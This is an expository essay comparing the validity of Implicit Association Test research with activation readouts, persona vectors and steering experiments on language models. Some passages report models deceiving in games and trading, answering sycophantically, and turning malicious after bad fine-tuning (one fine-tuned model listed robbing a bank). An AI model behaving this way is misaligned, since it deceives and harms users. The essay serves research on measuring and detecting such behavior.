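A direction can also detect something well without controlling it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports this for deception. It also cites Galeone and colleagues, who found that the direction for whether a model recognized a subject was at right angles to the one for refusing to answer questions about it. So a tester who has shown that a readout detects deceptive text still has to show that changing those activations changes the deception.

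A tester can check for deceit in particular by changing what the listener knows. Someone who says false things by mistake will say them to anyone, but a deceiver has a reason to lie only if the listener doesn't already know the truth. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran guessing games and simulated stock trading on two families of open models. Some behavior that looked deceptive did not come from the mechanism people might assume. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer, which is direct evidence of a deceptive mechanism. Even then, Shkolnikov argues, the aim may have come from elsewhere, such as a prompt telling the model to win at any cost.

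## Whether the scores predict behavior

A score that predicts what a person will do can be useful even if nobody knows whether it reflects the person's own attitude or an association they picked up from others. In hundreds of studies, psychologists have tested whether IAT scores predict behavior. Several teams have combined the results in meta-analyses, which average the correlations and give more weight to the more precise studies.

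Reviews of how well the scores predict behavior report very different averages. Greenwald and colleagues (2009) covered nine areas, including voting, shopping, drug use and the treatment of racial groups. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) covered only race and ethnicity. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019) covered behavior toward all kinds of social groups. For *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) collected new data from volunteers on the Project Implicit website instead of pooling old studies.

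| Year | What the scores had to predict | Evidence | IAT | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Behavior, judgments and bodily responses in nine areas | 122 reports, 14,900 people | .274 | .361 |
| 2013 | Discrimination by race or ethnicity | 46 reports, 86 samples | .14 | .12 |
| 2019 | Behavior toward social groups | 217 reports, 36,071 people | .14 | .11 |
| 2023 | 250 questions about social groups | 120,882 volunteers, four indirect tests | .079 | – |

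The 2019 figures are corrected for measurement error and show how much each kind of measure adds to the other in predicting behavior. The other years' figures are plain correlations. The squared IAT correlations correspond to 7.5% of the variance in behavior for 2009, 2% for 2013 and 0.6% for 2023.

In Greenwald and colleagues' 2009 meta-analysis, questionnaires predicted behavior better than the IAT overall, but the IAT did better in the 32 samples on behavior between Black and white people. Its average correlation with behavior there was .236, compared with .117 for self-report. Greenwald and colleagues suggested that people shade their answers on sensitive topics, a problem the IAT's inventors had hoped it would handle. Oswald and colleagues pointed out that questionnaires had done better in seven of the nine areas. Earlier meta-analyses had also put the correlation between openly stated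 prejudice and behavior at about .25, so the questionnaires in the IAT studies may have been poor.

### Which correlations belong in the average

Most of the gap between the 2009 and 2013 results comes from different rules for including correlations. Greenwald and colleagues included a correlation only if theory or the study's researchers gave a reason to expect it. Oswald and colleagues included any correlation between an IAT and something that arguably measured discrimination.

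A study by Amodio and Devine shows the difference. They gave people two race IATs, one about stereotypes (athletic or academic) and one about general liking, and also had them judge a Black person's academic ability. Both teams counted the correlation between the stereotype IAT and that judgment. Oswald and colleagues also counted the correlation between the liking IAT and the judgment, which the other team left out because its narrower rule gave no reason to expect one.

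In their 2015 reply, *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek sorted the correlations by which analysis had used them. The 100 that were identical in both analyses averaged .259, while the 52 that only the wider rule let in averaged .025. When they applied the narrower rule to the 2013 data on Black and white people, the average rose from .148 to .204, fairly close to the 2009 average of .236.

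The disputed correlations included 33 that concerned only how people treated or judged a white person, and these averaged −.02. The original researchers had mostly treated them as controls or left them out of their reports, but Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek concede that no strong theory supports leaving them out. A race IAT compares reactions to white and Black faces, so a person's score depends as much on how they react to white people as on how they react to Black people. Favoring one's own group is also a familiar source of discrimination.

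In *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, a review of the dispute, the philosopher Fuller (2021) concludes that both rules are defensible. The wide rule can dilute the average with links nobody should expect. The narrow rule relies on researchers' stated predictions, which they sometimes write after seeing the results. The narrow rule suits a test of the theory behind the IAT, provided the predictions came first. Someone who wants to know how far a race IAT can be trusted to pick out discrimination also needs to know about the cases where it failed to do so.

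### A wide spread and small studies

Kurdi and colleagues analyzed data from more than six times as many people as either earlier meta-analysis had on behavior toward social groups. They found that the correlation between IAT scores and behavior varied widely from study to study. Their 90% prediction interval implied that the true correlation in a new study would probably fall between −.14 and .32. They concluded that any single figure for the IAT would be misleading, and that researchers should ask when it predicts behavior.

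Individual studies could seldom show whether the scores predict behavior. Half had 40 people or fewer, enough to reliably detect only correlations of at least .43. Kurdi and colleagues wrote that many of the studies should never have been undertaken. They found no sign that researchers had held back disappointing results, since unpublished correlations averaged .146 and published ones .090.

The unique contributions of the implicit measure (.14) and the questionnaire (.11) are standardized weights. If two people report the same attitude but one scores a standard deviation higher on the implicit measure, their behavior is expected to differ by 0.14 standard deviations. This estimate is tentative because only 20% of the studies reported the internal consistency of the implicit measure, and only 33% reported that of the questionnaire. Kurdi and colleagues filled in the missing values by drawing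 them at random from a distribution based on the reported ones.

Study design explained more of the variation than theory did. The IAT predicted spontaneous acts, such as posture, no better than deliberate ones, such as votes, though many psychologists had expected it to. Correlations were higher when a study used a standard IAT with clearly opposite attributes, measured a behavior that compared two groups, matched the test closely to the behavior, and was designed mainly to examine the link between them. The 13 studies that did well on all of these had an average correlation of .37, and the six that did poorly on them averaged .02.

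The .37 is probably too high as a forecast. Kurdi and colleagues identified the helpful features from the same data they used to calculate it. Also, researchers who find a strong correlation by chance may then make it the main subject of their article.

Axt, Buttrick and Feng randomly assigned each volunteer to one of ten topics and one of four indirect tests, with more than 1,000 people in each combination, and asked 25 questions per topic. The IAT's average correlation with the answers was .21 for sexuality, .12 for race and .01 for gender and science. A version of the IAT that tests reactions only to the stigmatized group, such as Black people but not white people, had a slightly higher correlation overall (.098, against .079 for the standard IAT). This fits the near-zero correlations for the treatment of white people in the 2013 analysis.

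But the questions were about things like support for policies, past contact with a group, and how people expected to feel when meeting one of its members. The study therefore measures how well an IAT predicts other things people say about themselves. The figure for observed behavior might be higher or lower.

### Why two noisy measures can both seem to add something

Researchers often defend the IAT by showing that it improves predictions already based on a questionnaire. They put both scores into a regression, which estimates a weight for each score while holding the other fixed. If the IAT's weight is reliably above zero, they conclude it measures something the questionnaire misses.

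This conclusion does not follow. Suppose people have only one racial attitude, and it correlates at .50 with some behavior. A questionnaire correlates at .80 with the attitude and an IAT at .60, and everything else in both scores is random noise. The questionnaire then correlates with the behavior at .80 × .50 = .40, the IAT at .60 × .50 = .30, and the two tests with each other at .80 × .60 = .48. The regression weight for the IAT is

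(.30 − .40 × .48) / (1 − .48²) = .108 / .770 = .14.

The questionnaire alone accounts for 16% of the variance in behavior, and both tests together account for 17.5%. The IAT improves the prediction even though it measures nothing that the questionnaire does not. Both tests measure the attitude imperfectly, but their errors differ, so together they give a better estimate of it. If the questionnaire measured the attitude perfectly, its correlation with behavior would be .50 and its correlation with the IAT .60. The top of the fraction would then be .30 − .50 × .60 = 0, and the IAT would add nothing.

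Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of ratial attitudes*, ran a simulation of this kind with 1,000 imaginary people. Both tests were statistically significant predictors, with weights of .19 and .10, though Feraco had given neither any effect of its own. With a large enough sample, both tests will almost always be significant.

The extra 1.5 percentage points in the example are real and can improve a forecast, but it is a mistake to treat them as evidence of a separate implicit attitude. Latent variable models reduce this problem by filtering out much of the noise. Axt, Buttrick and Feng analyzed their data with and without these models, and for the IAT the two analyses agreed on 234 of the 250 questions. In the latent variable analysis, the IAT added predictive power beyond self-report on about a third of the questions, so noise alone does not seem to account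 for most of its gains there. However, these models also assume that the two kinds of test measure two separate attitudes.

### A joint test by supporters and critics

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports an adversarial collaboration on the IAT and similar tests, meaning that researchers who disagreed designed the study together and agreed to publish the result whatever it was. The team included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had worked on the skeptical 2013 analysis, and Eric Uhlmann, who had worked on the favorable 2009 analysis. They tested 2,114 white Americans with four indirect measures, four questionnaires and four laboratory tasks that measure discrimination.

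Self-report explained about 45% of the variance in discriminatory behavior, and the indirect measures explained about 2.5% more. There was some evidence that the indirect measures did better among people with weaker executive function (the ability to control attention and impulses) and among those less motivated to control prejudice, as theories of automatic prejudice would predict. The team agreed on the figures and wrote that one could read them optimistically or pessimistically.

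Both percentages come from a latent variable model, so they describe attitudes and behavior with measurement error removed. A tester has only the noisy scores, which predict behavior less well. The behavioral tasks were also not very consistent, which would have lowered the raw correlations further.

Feraco objects that the model treats implicit and explicit attitudes as separate causes of discrimination and omits any general racial attitude behind both. When Feraco added one, the part specific to the questionnaires still had a large weight of about .60, and the general attitude had a weight of about .15. The part specific to the indirect tests had a weight of about .09, which could be due to chance (p = .23).

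In Feraco's published code, the general attitude is estimated from only two factors, implicit and explicit. The model then has to divide two relationships with discrimination among three causes, and the data alone cannot determine how. The reanalysis shows that the 2.5% depends on the original model's assumptions, but it is weak evidence that the true figure is zero.

Ulrich Schimmack, who had argued earlier that the IAT and questionnaires measure a single attitude, made a more specific criticism of the implicit factor in *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, a post on his blog, Replication Index. Evaluative priming shared less than 1% of its variance with the factor, and the affect misattribution procedure about 6%. The factor therefore mostly reflects two versions of the IAT, which use nearly the same procedure. The published model assumes that these two versions have nothing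 in common except the attitude. If skill at fast sorting also affects both scores, its effect becomes part of the model's estimate of implicit prejudice.

Schimmack then tried models with other assumptions. One with a single attitude behind all 12 measures fit very well once it allowed for extra correlation between the two IATs, between two of the questionnaires and between two of the behavioral tasks. Another assumed that the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure measure implicit attitudes equally well, which raised the estimated correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes from .41 to .74, with a 95% interval from .56 to .92. That interval excludes 1, so even this model leaves some room for two attitudes.

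I think the criticism of the two IATs is the stronger one, because people's IAT scores do partly reflect a general skill at the task. But it matters more for theory than for practice, because adding the indirect tests to questionnaires improves predictions of laboratory behavior by at most a few percent.

### The argument that small effects add up

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek accept that the correlations are small but argue that they still matter to society, because a small bias can affect many people, or the same person many times.

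They illustrate the effect of repetition with a calculation. Suppose that on each of a series of occasions, such as job reviews or doctor's visits, 99% of the majority group and 98% of a minority group avoid harm. After 25 occasions, 0.99²⁵ = 78% of the majority have avoided harm every time, compared with 0.98²⁵ = 60% of the minority. The gap has grown from one percentage point to about 17, even though the correlation between group and outcome on any single occasion is only .041.

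Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek also cite a trial of aspirin in male doctors that was stopped early because the benefit was so clear, even though the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was .035. They estimate that regular small doses could prevent about 420,000 heart attacks over five years among American men aged 50 or older.

Both examples show that a small effect can be important, but they differ from an IAT correlation, which measures how well the test identifies people who treat a group worse. The aspirin figure comes from a randomized experiment, so it shows that aspirin caused the difference. The job review example measures how much worse one group fares. Discrimination could do enormous harm even if the IAT could not identify who was responsible.

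In another example, which does use the IAT, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek imagine giving a race IAT to all the police officers in a city, and borrow figures on stops from New York. With a correlation of .148, they calculate that the difference in stops between Black and white people would shrink by 9,976 a year, or 5.7% of all stops, if every officer scored one standard deviation below the average instead of one above it. The calculation assumes that whatever lowers the scores would also change how officers behave. It also uses the variation between 76 precincts to estimate the variation between officers, which may be larger or smaller.

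For comparison, Fuller notes that ibuprofen's effect on headache pain has a correlation of about .14, and that tests of general mental ability correlate with job performance at .28 to .38. Fuller finds it plausible that implicit bias has significant effects on groups, but does not claim that the correlations prove it causes them.

The same correlations look much weaker when applied to a single person. Suppose a tester predicts that everyone in the upper half of IAT scores will also be in the upper half for discrimination. With no correlation, 50 of every 100 predictions would be right. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek calculate that a correlation of .30 would make about 62 right, and the same method gives about 56 for .148. This is one reason they warn against using the test to classify individuals.

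### Matching the test to the act

Psychologists knew well before the IAT that general attitudes predict particular acts poorly. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein proposed the correspondence principle, under which a measure predicts an act best when both concern the same action, target, context and time. For example, asking people whether they intend to swim on Tuesday morning predicts who will swim then much better than asking whether they like exercise.

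Oswald and colleagues found that IAT researchers had mostly failed to match their questionnaires to the behavior being predicted. In studies of how people judge a defendant's guilt, for example, the questionnaire might ask about general feelings toward ethnic groups, when a question about how criminal people think the groups are would have been more relevant. This mismatch puts self-report at a disadvantage, so the IAT can look better by comparison.

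In principle, a closer match should help the IAT too. Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji (2021) tested this in *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, using a real lawsuit. It accused a company of discrimination after Chastity Jones, a Black woman in Alabama, lost a job offer because she refused to cut off her dreadlocks. White volunteers read arguments from both sides and rated their agreement with statements such as "the company showed racial bias".

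The volunteers also took an IAT on hair, which used drawings of the same Black women with straight hair and with curly hair. The hair IAT predicted their views of the case beyond what two questionnaires predicted, with a weight of .10 in a study of 622 people. Two further studies added an ordinary race IAT. The hair IAT had a weight of .12 in both, and the race IAT had weights of .09 and .10.

When Kurdi and his co-authors pooled their results, the specific test predicted the outcome no better than the general one (p = .61). Volunteers' answers about how dreadlocks and afros make women look predicted it much better than either test, with weights around .40. The outcome was also measured with questionnaire ratings, which gives questionnaires an advantage.

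The 2019 meta-analysis found a similar pattern. A coder who did not know the results rated how well each measure matched the behavior. Questionnaires that matched better predicted behavior clearly better, but the rating made no reliable difference for implicit measures. The correspondence principle has good support for questions that people answer deliberately, but for IATs it remains a reasonable, unconfirmed idea.

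### Personality tests against the clock

Most IATs measure attitudes to groups, but a few measure personality. These are the closest human equivalent of a trait readout from a language model. In a shyness IAT, a person sorts words that refer to themselves or to others, along with words such as "inhibited" and "daring". Someone who sorts faster when "me" shares a key with the shy words gets a high shyness score.

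Jens Asendorpf, Rainer Banse and Daniel Mücke (2002), in *Double Dissociation Between Implicit and Explicit Personality Self-Concept*, gave students an Implicit Association Test (IAT) and a questionnaire, then filmed them in a situation meant to make people shy. The IAT predicted signs that are hard to control, such as a tense posture, while the questionnaire predicted behavior that people can easily control, such as how much they spoke. Theories of automatic and deliberate behavior predict this pattern, but Kurdi and colleagues later failed to find it across studies of social groups.

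Mitja Back, Stefan Schmukle and Boris Egloff (2009) extended the approach to all the Big Five traits, using behavior observed directly in the laboratory. In *Predicting Actual Behavior From the Explicit and Implicit Self-Concept of Personality*, they report that adding the IAT to the questionnaire improved predictions of behavior for neuroticism and extraversion, but not for the other three traits. Personality was one of the seven areas where self-report outperformed the IAT in the 2009 meta-analysis. So a trait test that avoids questions can add to a questionnaire for some traits, but does not replace it.

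### Asking language models about a particular task

Researchers have recently begun to test whether a language model's answers about itself predict its behavior. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jana Jung and colleagues (2025) studied questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They found that the scores did not match the models' behavior on practical tasks, and sometimes correlated negatively with it.

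Such failures might mean that models' self-reports are worthless, or that the researchers had asked the wrong questions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tried to find out which. They gave 11 models the Big Five questionnaire, which psychologists do not expect to predict specific acts well, and another based on Ajzen's theory of planned behavior, which asks about intentions and attitudes toward a particular task. For example, a Big Five item might be about being cautious in general, while the matching specific item asks whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

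The models then played a risky card game, faced pressure to agree with others, gave and revised their confidence in answers, and took a text version of the IAT. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model about 54 times under different settings and standing instructions, and correlated each model's questionnaire answers with its behavior across those runs. The correlations therefore compare runs of the same model, not different models, and show whether a model plays more carefully in the runs where it describes itself as more careful.

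When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behavior at an average of .40 over the first three tasks, which is in the range psychologists find between people's intentions and their behavior. The best Big Five traits reached only .06 to .07 on those tasks, and their intervals all included zero. This strongly supports the correspondence principle, at least within a conversation.

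The specific questions also described one of two opposite policies for the task, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. Models tended to adopt the policy they had just evaluated without being told to, so the questionnaire was partly producing the behavior it seemed to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the study with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so the model could not see its earlier answers. The table shows the results and how well each behavior matched between the two setups.

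| Task | Correlation with self-report, same conversation | Correlation with self-report, separate conversations | Consistency of the behavior itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Agreeing under pressure (sycophancy) | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Text version of the IAT | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Sycophancy is the clearest case. The self-reports were fairly consistent from one setup to the other (.59), but the behavior was not consistent at all, and a questionnaire can't predict behavior that changes whenever the surrounding text does. For honesty, the link between self-reports and behavior held up better after the separation. Pooled over all the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a reliable positive link. For Qwen 235B, the average fell from .72 to −.14.

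On the IAT, models gave more stereotyped results in runs where they stated a stronger intention to sort without bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as support for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. This is less convincing than a positive correlation would have been, since a theory that fits either sign is hard to refute. The .40 average excludes this task, and including it lowers the average to .25.

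They also gave the models 30 different personas to see whether a stable identity would restore the link between self-reports and behavior. The personas made the self-reports more consistent between conversations, but did not restore the link in any of the nine models that had lost it. For honesty, the correlation fell from .53 to .38. Giving a chatbot a careful persona may therefore make it describe itself as careful more consistently without making it behave more carefully.

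### Predicting replies from activations

Activation readouts might do better, because they don't require asking the model anything. The best-known evidence comes from *Persona Vectors*, in which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) built trait directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They either gave the model standing instructions that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, or showed it varying numbers of examples of the behavior. They projected the model's activations onto the trait direction at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replied. A judge model then scored how strongly the reply showed the trait.

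The projections and the scores correlated at .75 to .83, about twice the average of .37 for the 13 best-designed IAT studies. But Chen and colleagues had deliberately made the conditions very different, which raises a correlation. Height, for example, predicts weight far better in a group that mixes toddlers with adults than among adults alone. They report that most of the correlation came from differences between kinds of prompt, such as encouraging and discouraging ones, and that it was weaker within a single kind. They caution that the method may be less reliable for subtle changes in ordinary use.

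They also trained the models further on sets of texts, some containing bad behavior, and measured how far this moved the activations along each direction. The movement correlated at .76 to .97 with how strongly the retrained models showed the corresponding trait. This is closer to what psychologists do when they compare people, because each retrained model is a separate case. However, movement along the direction for one trait also correlated with the scores for other traits, at .34 to .86, so some of the agreement reflects training that made several kinds of bad behavior more common.

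A test is even easier for a readout to pass when the tester averages activations over the same reply that a judge scores. Both numbers then describe the same words, so a cheerful reply will get a high reading for cheerfulness and a high score from the judge. The direction may also have come from replies that a similar judge selected, which builds the judge's idea of the trait into the readout. A high correlation shows that the readout can recognize the trait in text, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the readout can predict behavior, because the reply has already been written.

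Predicting behavior from the last token of the prompt is harder, since the model has not yet written its reply. But the prompt already contains the instruction that produces the behavior. If it tells the model to be evil, a person reading it could make the same prediction without any activations. *The Assistant Axis* used a harder test, in which the harmful request came only after the activation reading, and found correlations of .39 to .52.

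Testing whether a readout predicts later conduct would mean taking the readout in one set of conversations and recording behavior in others, with different users and topics. The sycophancy result from Kocielnik and colleagues shows how much predictive power can be lost between the two sets. They had no access to activations, so their study can't show whether a readout would have lost less of it than a questionnaire.

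A tester would also need to check how much the readout improves on a forecast made either by asking the model about the specific task or by having a judge read twenty of its past conversations. The regression problem applies here too. The judge's score and the readout are both imperfect measures of the model's tendency, so with enough data the readout will almost certainly seem to add something, even if it contains only what the judge could have found by reading more conversations. A company that wants a better forecast can still use the gain. But to claim that the activations reveal something the transcripts do not, it would have to show that the gain remains when the judge reads hundreds of conversations.

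## Experiments that change the score

A score can predict behavior without measuring anything that causes it. Suppose people who grow up in a prejudiced town absorb a negative association with Black people and also learn to keep their distance from them. Their IAT scores would predict how far they sit from a Black interviewer even if the association didn't affect where they sat, because both the association and the habit of keeping their distance came from growing up there.

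An experiment can distinguish these possibilities. If the IAT measures a cause of seating distance, a procedure that lowers people's scores should also make them sit closer. Researchers assign people to the procedure at random, so upbringing can't explain a later difference. If scores fall but seating distance stays the same, the association may not be a cause, or the procedure may have changed the score without changing the association.

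### Changing people's scores

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 experiments with 87,418 participants. In each experiment, researchers tried to strengthen or weaken an existing association, then gave participants an implicit measure.

The experiments rarely made the same comparison. Many compared a procedure with a neutral task, while others compared two procedures with each other. Forscher and colleagues therefore used network meta-analysis, a method from medicine that combines direct and indirect comparisons. Suppose some studies find that procedure A lowers scores by 0.30 standard deviations compared with a neutral task, and others find that procedure B lowers them by 0.10. Then A should lower scores by 0.20 more than B, even if no study has compared the two directly. If some studies have, the method combines their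 results with the indirect estimate. It assumes that a procedure has about the same effect whichever other procedures are tested alongside it, and a check found no significant violation of this assumption (p = .107).

Forscher and colleagues sorted the procedures into 12 categories, including the neutral tasks. The table shows some of the effects on implicit measures, in standard deviations. A negative number means less bias than after a neutral task.

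| Procedure | Example | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people a goal to show less bias | Remind them of norms against prejudice | −0.29 | −0.37 to −0.21 |
| Weaken the association directly | Show admired Black people and disliked white people | −0.23 | −0.30 to −0.16 |
| Weaken it indirectly | Have people take a Black person's perspective | −0.23 | −0.30 to −0.16 |
| Affirm people's identity | Tell them they are competent or moral | −0.02 | −0.20 to 0.17 |
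| Threaten people's identity | Tell them they must give a speech to judges | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Strengthen the association directly | Show admired white people and disliked Black people | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.28 |
| Tax people's mental resources | Have them hold a multi-digit number in mind | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.40 |

All the average effects on implicit measures were below 0.30. If D scores have a standard deviation of 0.40, an effect of 0.23 shifts the average score by about 0.09, less than the 0.15 that Project Implicit used to call a weak bias. The true effects are probably smaller, because statistically nonsignificant results appeared only about 0.37 times as often as expected, which suggests that researchers left some unpublished or kept analyzing until they found an effect.

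Questionnaire answers changed less than implicit scores did. Only 94 of the 571 samples included a measure of behavior, and behavior hardly changed. Procedures that directly weakened the association reduced biased behavior by 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.20. The one larger effect came from six threatening procedures, which changed behavior by 0.39 but implicit measures by only 0.05.

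#### Did the score carry the change?

Forscher and colleagues also tested for mediation, meaning whether a procedure changed behavior by changing the score or whatever the score measures. This requires estimating the effect of the procedure on the score and the relation between score and behavior among people who went through the same procedure. The indirect effect is the product of these two estimates, so it is zero if either one is zero.

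In the 63 samples with enough data, no category of procedure had an indirect effect on behavior that differed reliably from zero. The estimates also varied so little across studies that Forscher and colleagues doubted mediation had occurred in an undetected subset of studies.

But how large an effect should anyone have expected? Implicit scores and behavior correlated at .09 in these experiments. Suppose the whole correlation were causal. A procedure that lowered scores by 0.23 standard deviations would then change behavior by

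0.23 × 0.09 = 0.02

standard deviations. Allowing for the IAT's reliability of .50 doubles this to 0.04, because noise hides part of the change in the attitude and part of its link with behavior. Either number is far too small for a typical psychology experiment to detect. The analysis therefore can't tell a weak cause from no cause at all. It is much better evidence against a practical hope, that brief procedures for retraining people's associations will noticeably change what they do. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek's estimate for police stops in New York depends on a similar hope.

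Random assignment rules out confounds only for the first link. People are not randomly assigned the score they end up with, so something else may affect both score and behavior. Cooperative participants, for example, might try harder to look unbiased on both. Such confounds usually make mediation look stronger than it is. A confound could also hide mediation if the procedure set off a second process that pushed behavior the other way, but Forscher and colleagues could not say what that process would be.

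### Why behavior might not follow

One defense of implicit measures is that the procedures were too brief. Only 17 samples went through a procedure lasting more than one session, and only 38 took an implicit measure after a delay. The changes can fade within days, as they did in the 2016 campus study by Calvin Lai and colleagues that the bias-of-crowds argument later drew on. These are good reasons to doubt that a short exercise can undo years of experience, but they don't explain why behavior changed so little in experiments that measured it in the same session, while the scores were still lower.

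Also, 82% of the samples consisted entirely of students, who may be unusually easy to influence. Weakening an association indirectly changed students' scores by 0.28 standard deviations and other people's by only 0.08. But giving people a goal to show less bias worked better outside universities (0.44 compared with 0.24). A broader range of people might give different results, but it is hard to predict in which direction.

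The measures of behavior were often weak. Many recorded a single act, such as where someone sat, and some recorded only what people said they would do. One study used decisions about donating to children in slums in South Africa or Colombia. Random error in such measures makes real effects look smaller. Forscher and colleagues point out that error in the *implicit* measure could hide mediation but could not explain why behavior barely changed.

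A procedure may also change how people do the task without changing the association. Some procedures in the "goal" category told people to fake their scores. Early studies suggested that people could not fake an IAT, but later ones found that they could if the instructions were specific enough. Someone who deliberately slows down on the easy pairing gets a lower D score without feeling any differently about anyone. People can also sort the items by a shortcut or get better at suppressing a wrong response. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, a 2022 editorial, lists both among the reasons the IAT predicts behavior poorly. In *Change the bias, change the behavior?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Lai compares such changes to moving the mercury in a thermometer without heating the room.

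The last possibility, which Forscher and colleagues call the scar interpretation, is that the associations have little or no effect on behavior. People's surroundings keep pairing certain ideas, and the pairing leaves a mark in memory. The mark could still help predict behavior, since the same surroundings affect both, but removing it would not change behavior much. Changing the surroundings would be more effective, for example by having employers write down the requirements for a job before they look at applicants.

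Lai is uneasy with this conclusion because decades of other experiments show people evaluating things without intending to. Experiments on new attitudes also count against it. Smith, Ratliff and Nosek (2012) told people about unfamiliar policies, randomly attributing each one to Democrats or Republicans. Implicit attitudes toward the policies accounted for the effect of the party label on stated attitudes, immediately and five days later. But the outcome was another attitude, and the link from implicit to stated attitudes was as open to confounding as the corresponding link in the other mediation studies. The scar interpretation remains possible but unproven, largely because researchers have no way to change an association without also changing the person's mood, effort or strategy.

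### Changing the activations themselves

With a language model, researchers can change the measured quantity directly. Steering raises the reading by a known amount while the prompt, the model and its other settings stay the same. If the direction were like the mercury in Lai's thermometer, steering along it would change only the reading.

The best-known experiment of this kind is in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies a side effect of training called emergent misalignment. If developers train GPT-4o further on code with security holes, or on bad advice about one subject such as car maintenance, it starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

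To see what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. It used 64 of its 2.1 million directions, called latents, for each token. The researchers ran 44 test questions through the model before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most.

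They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents, using a push 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. For the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten latents. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the retrained models behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting it worked almost completely on the model trained on insecure code and less well on the one trained on bad legal advice.

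Wang and colleagues selected these latents for their power to cause misalignment, so that effect is unsurprising. It is more impressive that the same latents could suppress misalignment in several models with different training. The toxic persona latent's activity also rose without any steering, and the size of the rise perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. Its activity had already risen when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions.

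*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects in four open models. Steering with individual latents produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and brought misaligned models back almost to their original rates of misalignment. A latent's ability to cause a behavior still has to be tested separately from its ability to correct it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that many latents that could restore good behavior had only a limited ability to cause bad behavior when steered in the opposite direction.

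Anthropic researchers have applied the method to emotions. They found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported that these influence what the model writes. They described Claude as having "functional emotions", without claiming that it feels them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes this description. Emotions in animals and people also reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and the paper argues that Claude's representations change the output without doing this. Steering alone can't settle the disagreement, because showing that a "desperation" direction affects the output doesn't show that the effects resemble those of desperation.

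### Would any push have done the same?

Any large change to a model's activations may disturb its answers, so the usual control is a random direction of the same length. Random directions did almost nothing in OLMo-3, but sometimes moved a small Llama model's ratings of its own state as much as the real direction did. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that adding or removing directions for moral concepts had the expected effects. The paper acknowledges that, without a random control, its results can't separate the effect of a particular concept from the effect of interfering with the model at all.

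*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a clear result. It used 200 questions to find a direction that separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones, then steered the model along that direction on 617 other questions. The outcome differed by 9.1 percentage points between steering one way and steering the other. The difference was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for one at right angles to the correctness direction, and neither differed reliably from zero. The correctness direction did at least four points better than the controls in all six models tested. The same design would work for a character trait, though correctness is not one.

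A random direction is a lenient control, because it probably corresponds to nothing the model represents. The direction for a different trait is stricter, since it tests whether the effect is specific, much as discriminant validity does for a questionnaire. When Wang and colleagues compared their latents on several kinds of bad behavior, steering with the toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. However, no single latent reproduced the mix of bad behavior seen in any retrained model, so steering with the toxic persona only partly imitates emergent misalignment.

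### Is the push a realistic size?

A direction might control behavior when researchers steer strongly along it but matter little in ordinary use. Similarly, a large dose of caffeine can keep almost anyone awake, but caffeine may explain little about why some people sleep better than others.

A push that looks moderate as a fraction of the whole activation can be extreme along a single direction. Suppose an activation has 5,000 coordinates and its length is spread evenly over them. Its typical size along any one direction is 1/√5,000 of its length, or about 1.4%. A push of 0.4 times its length is about 28 times that size. Real activations are not spread evenly, and a model may use a trait direction much more than an average one, so the true ratio could be far smaller.

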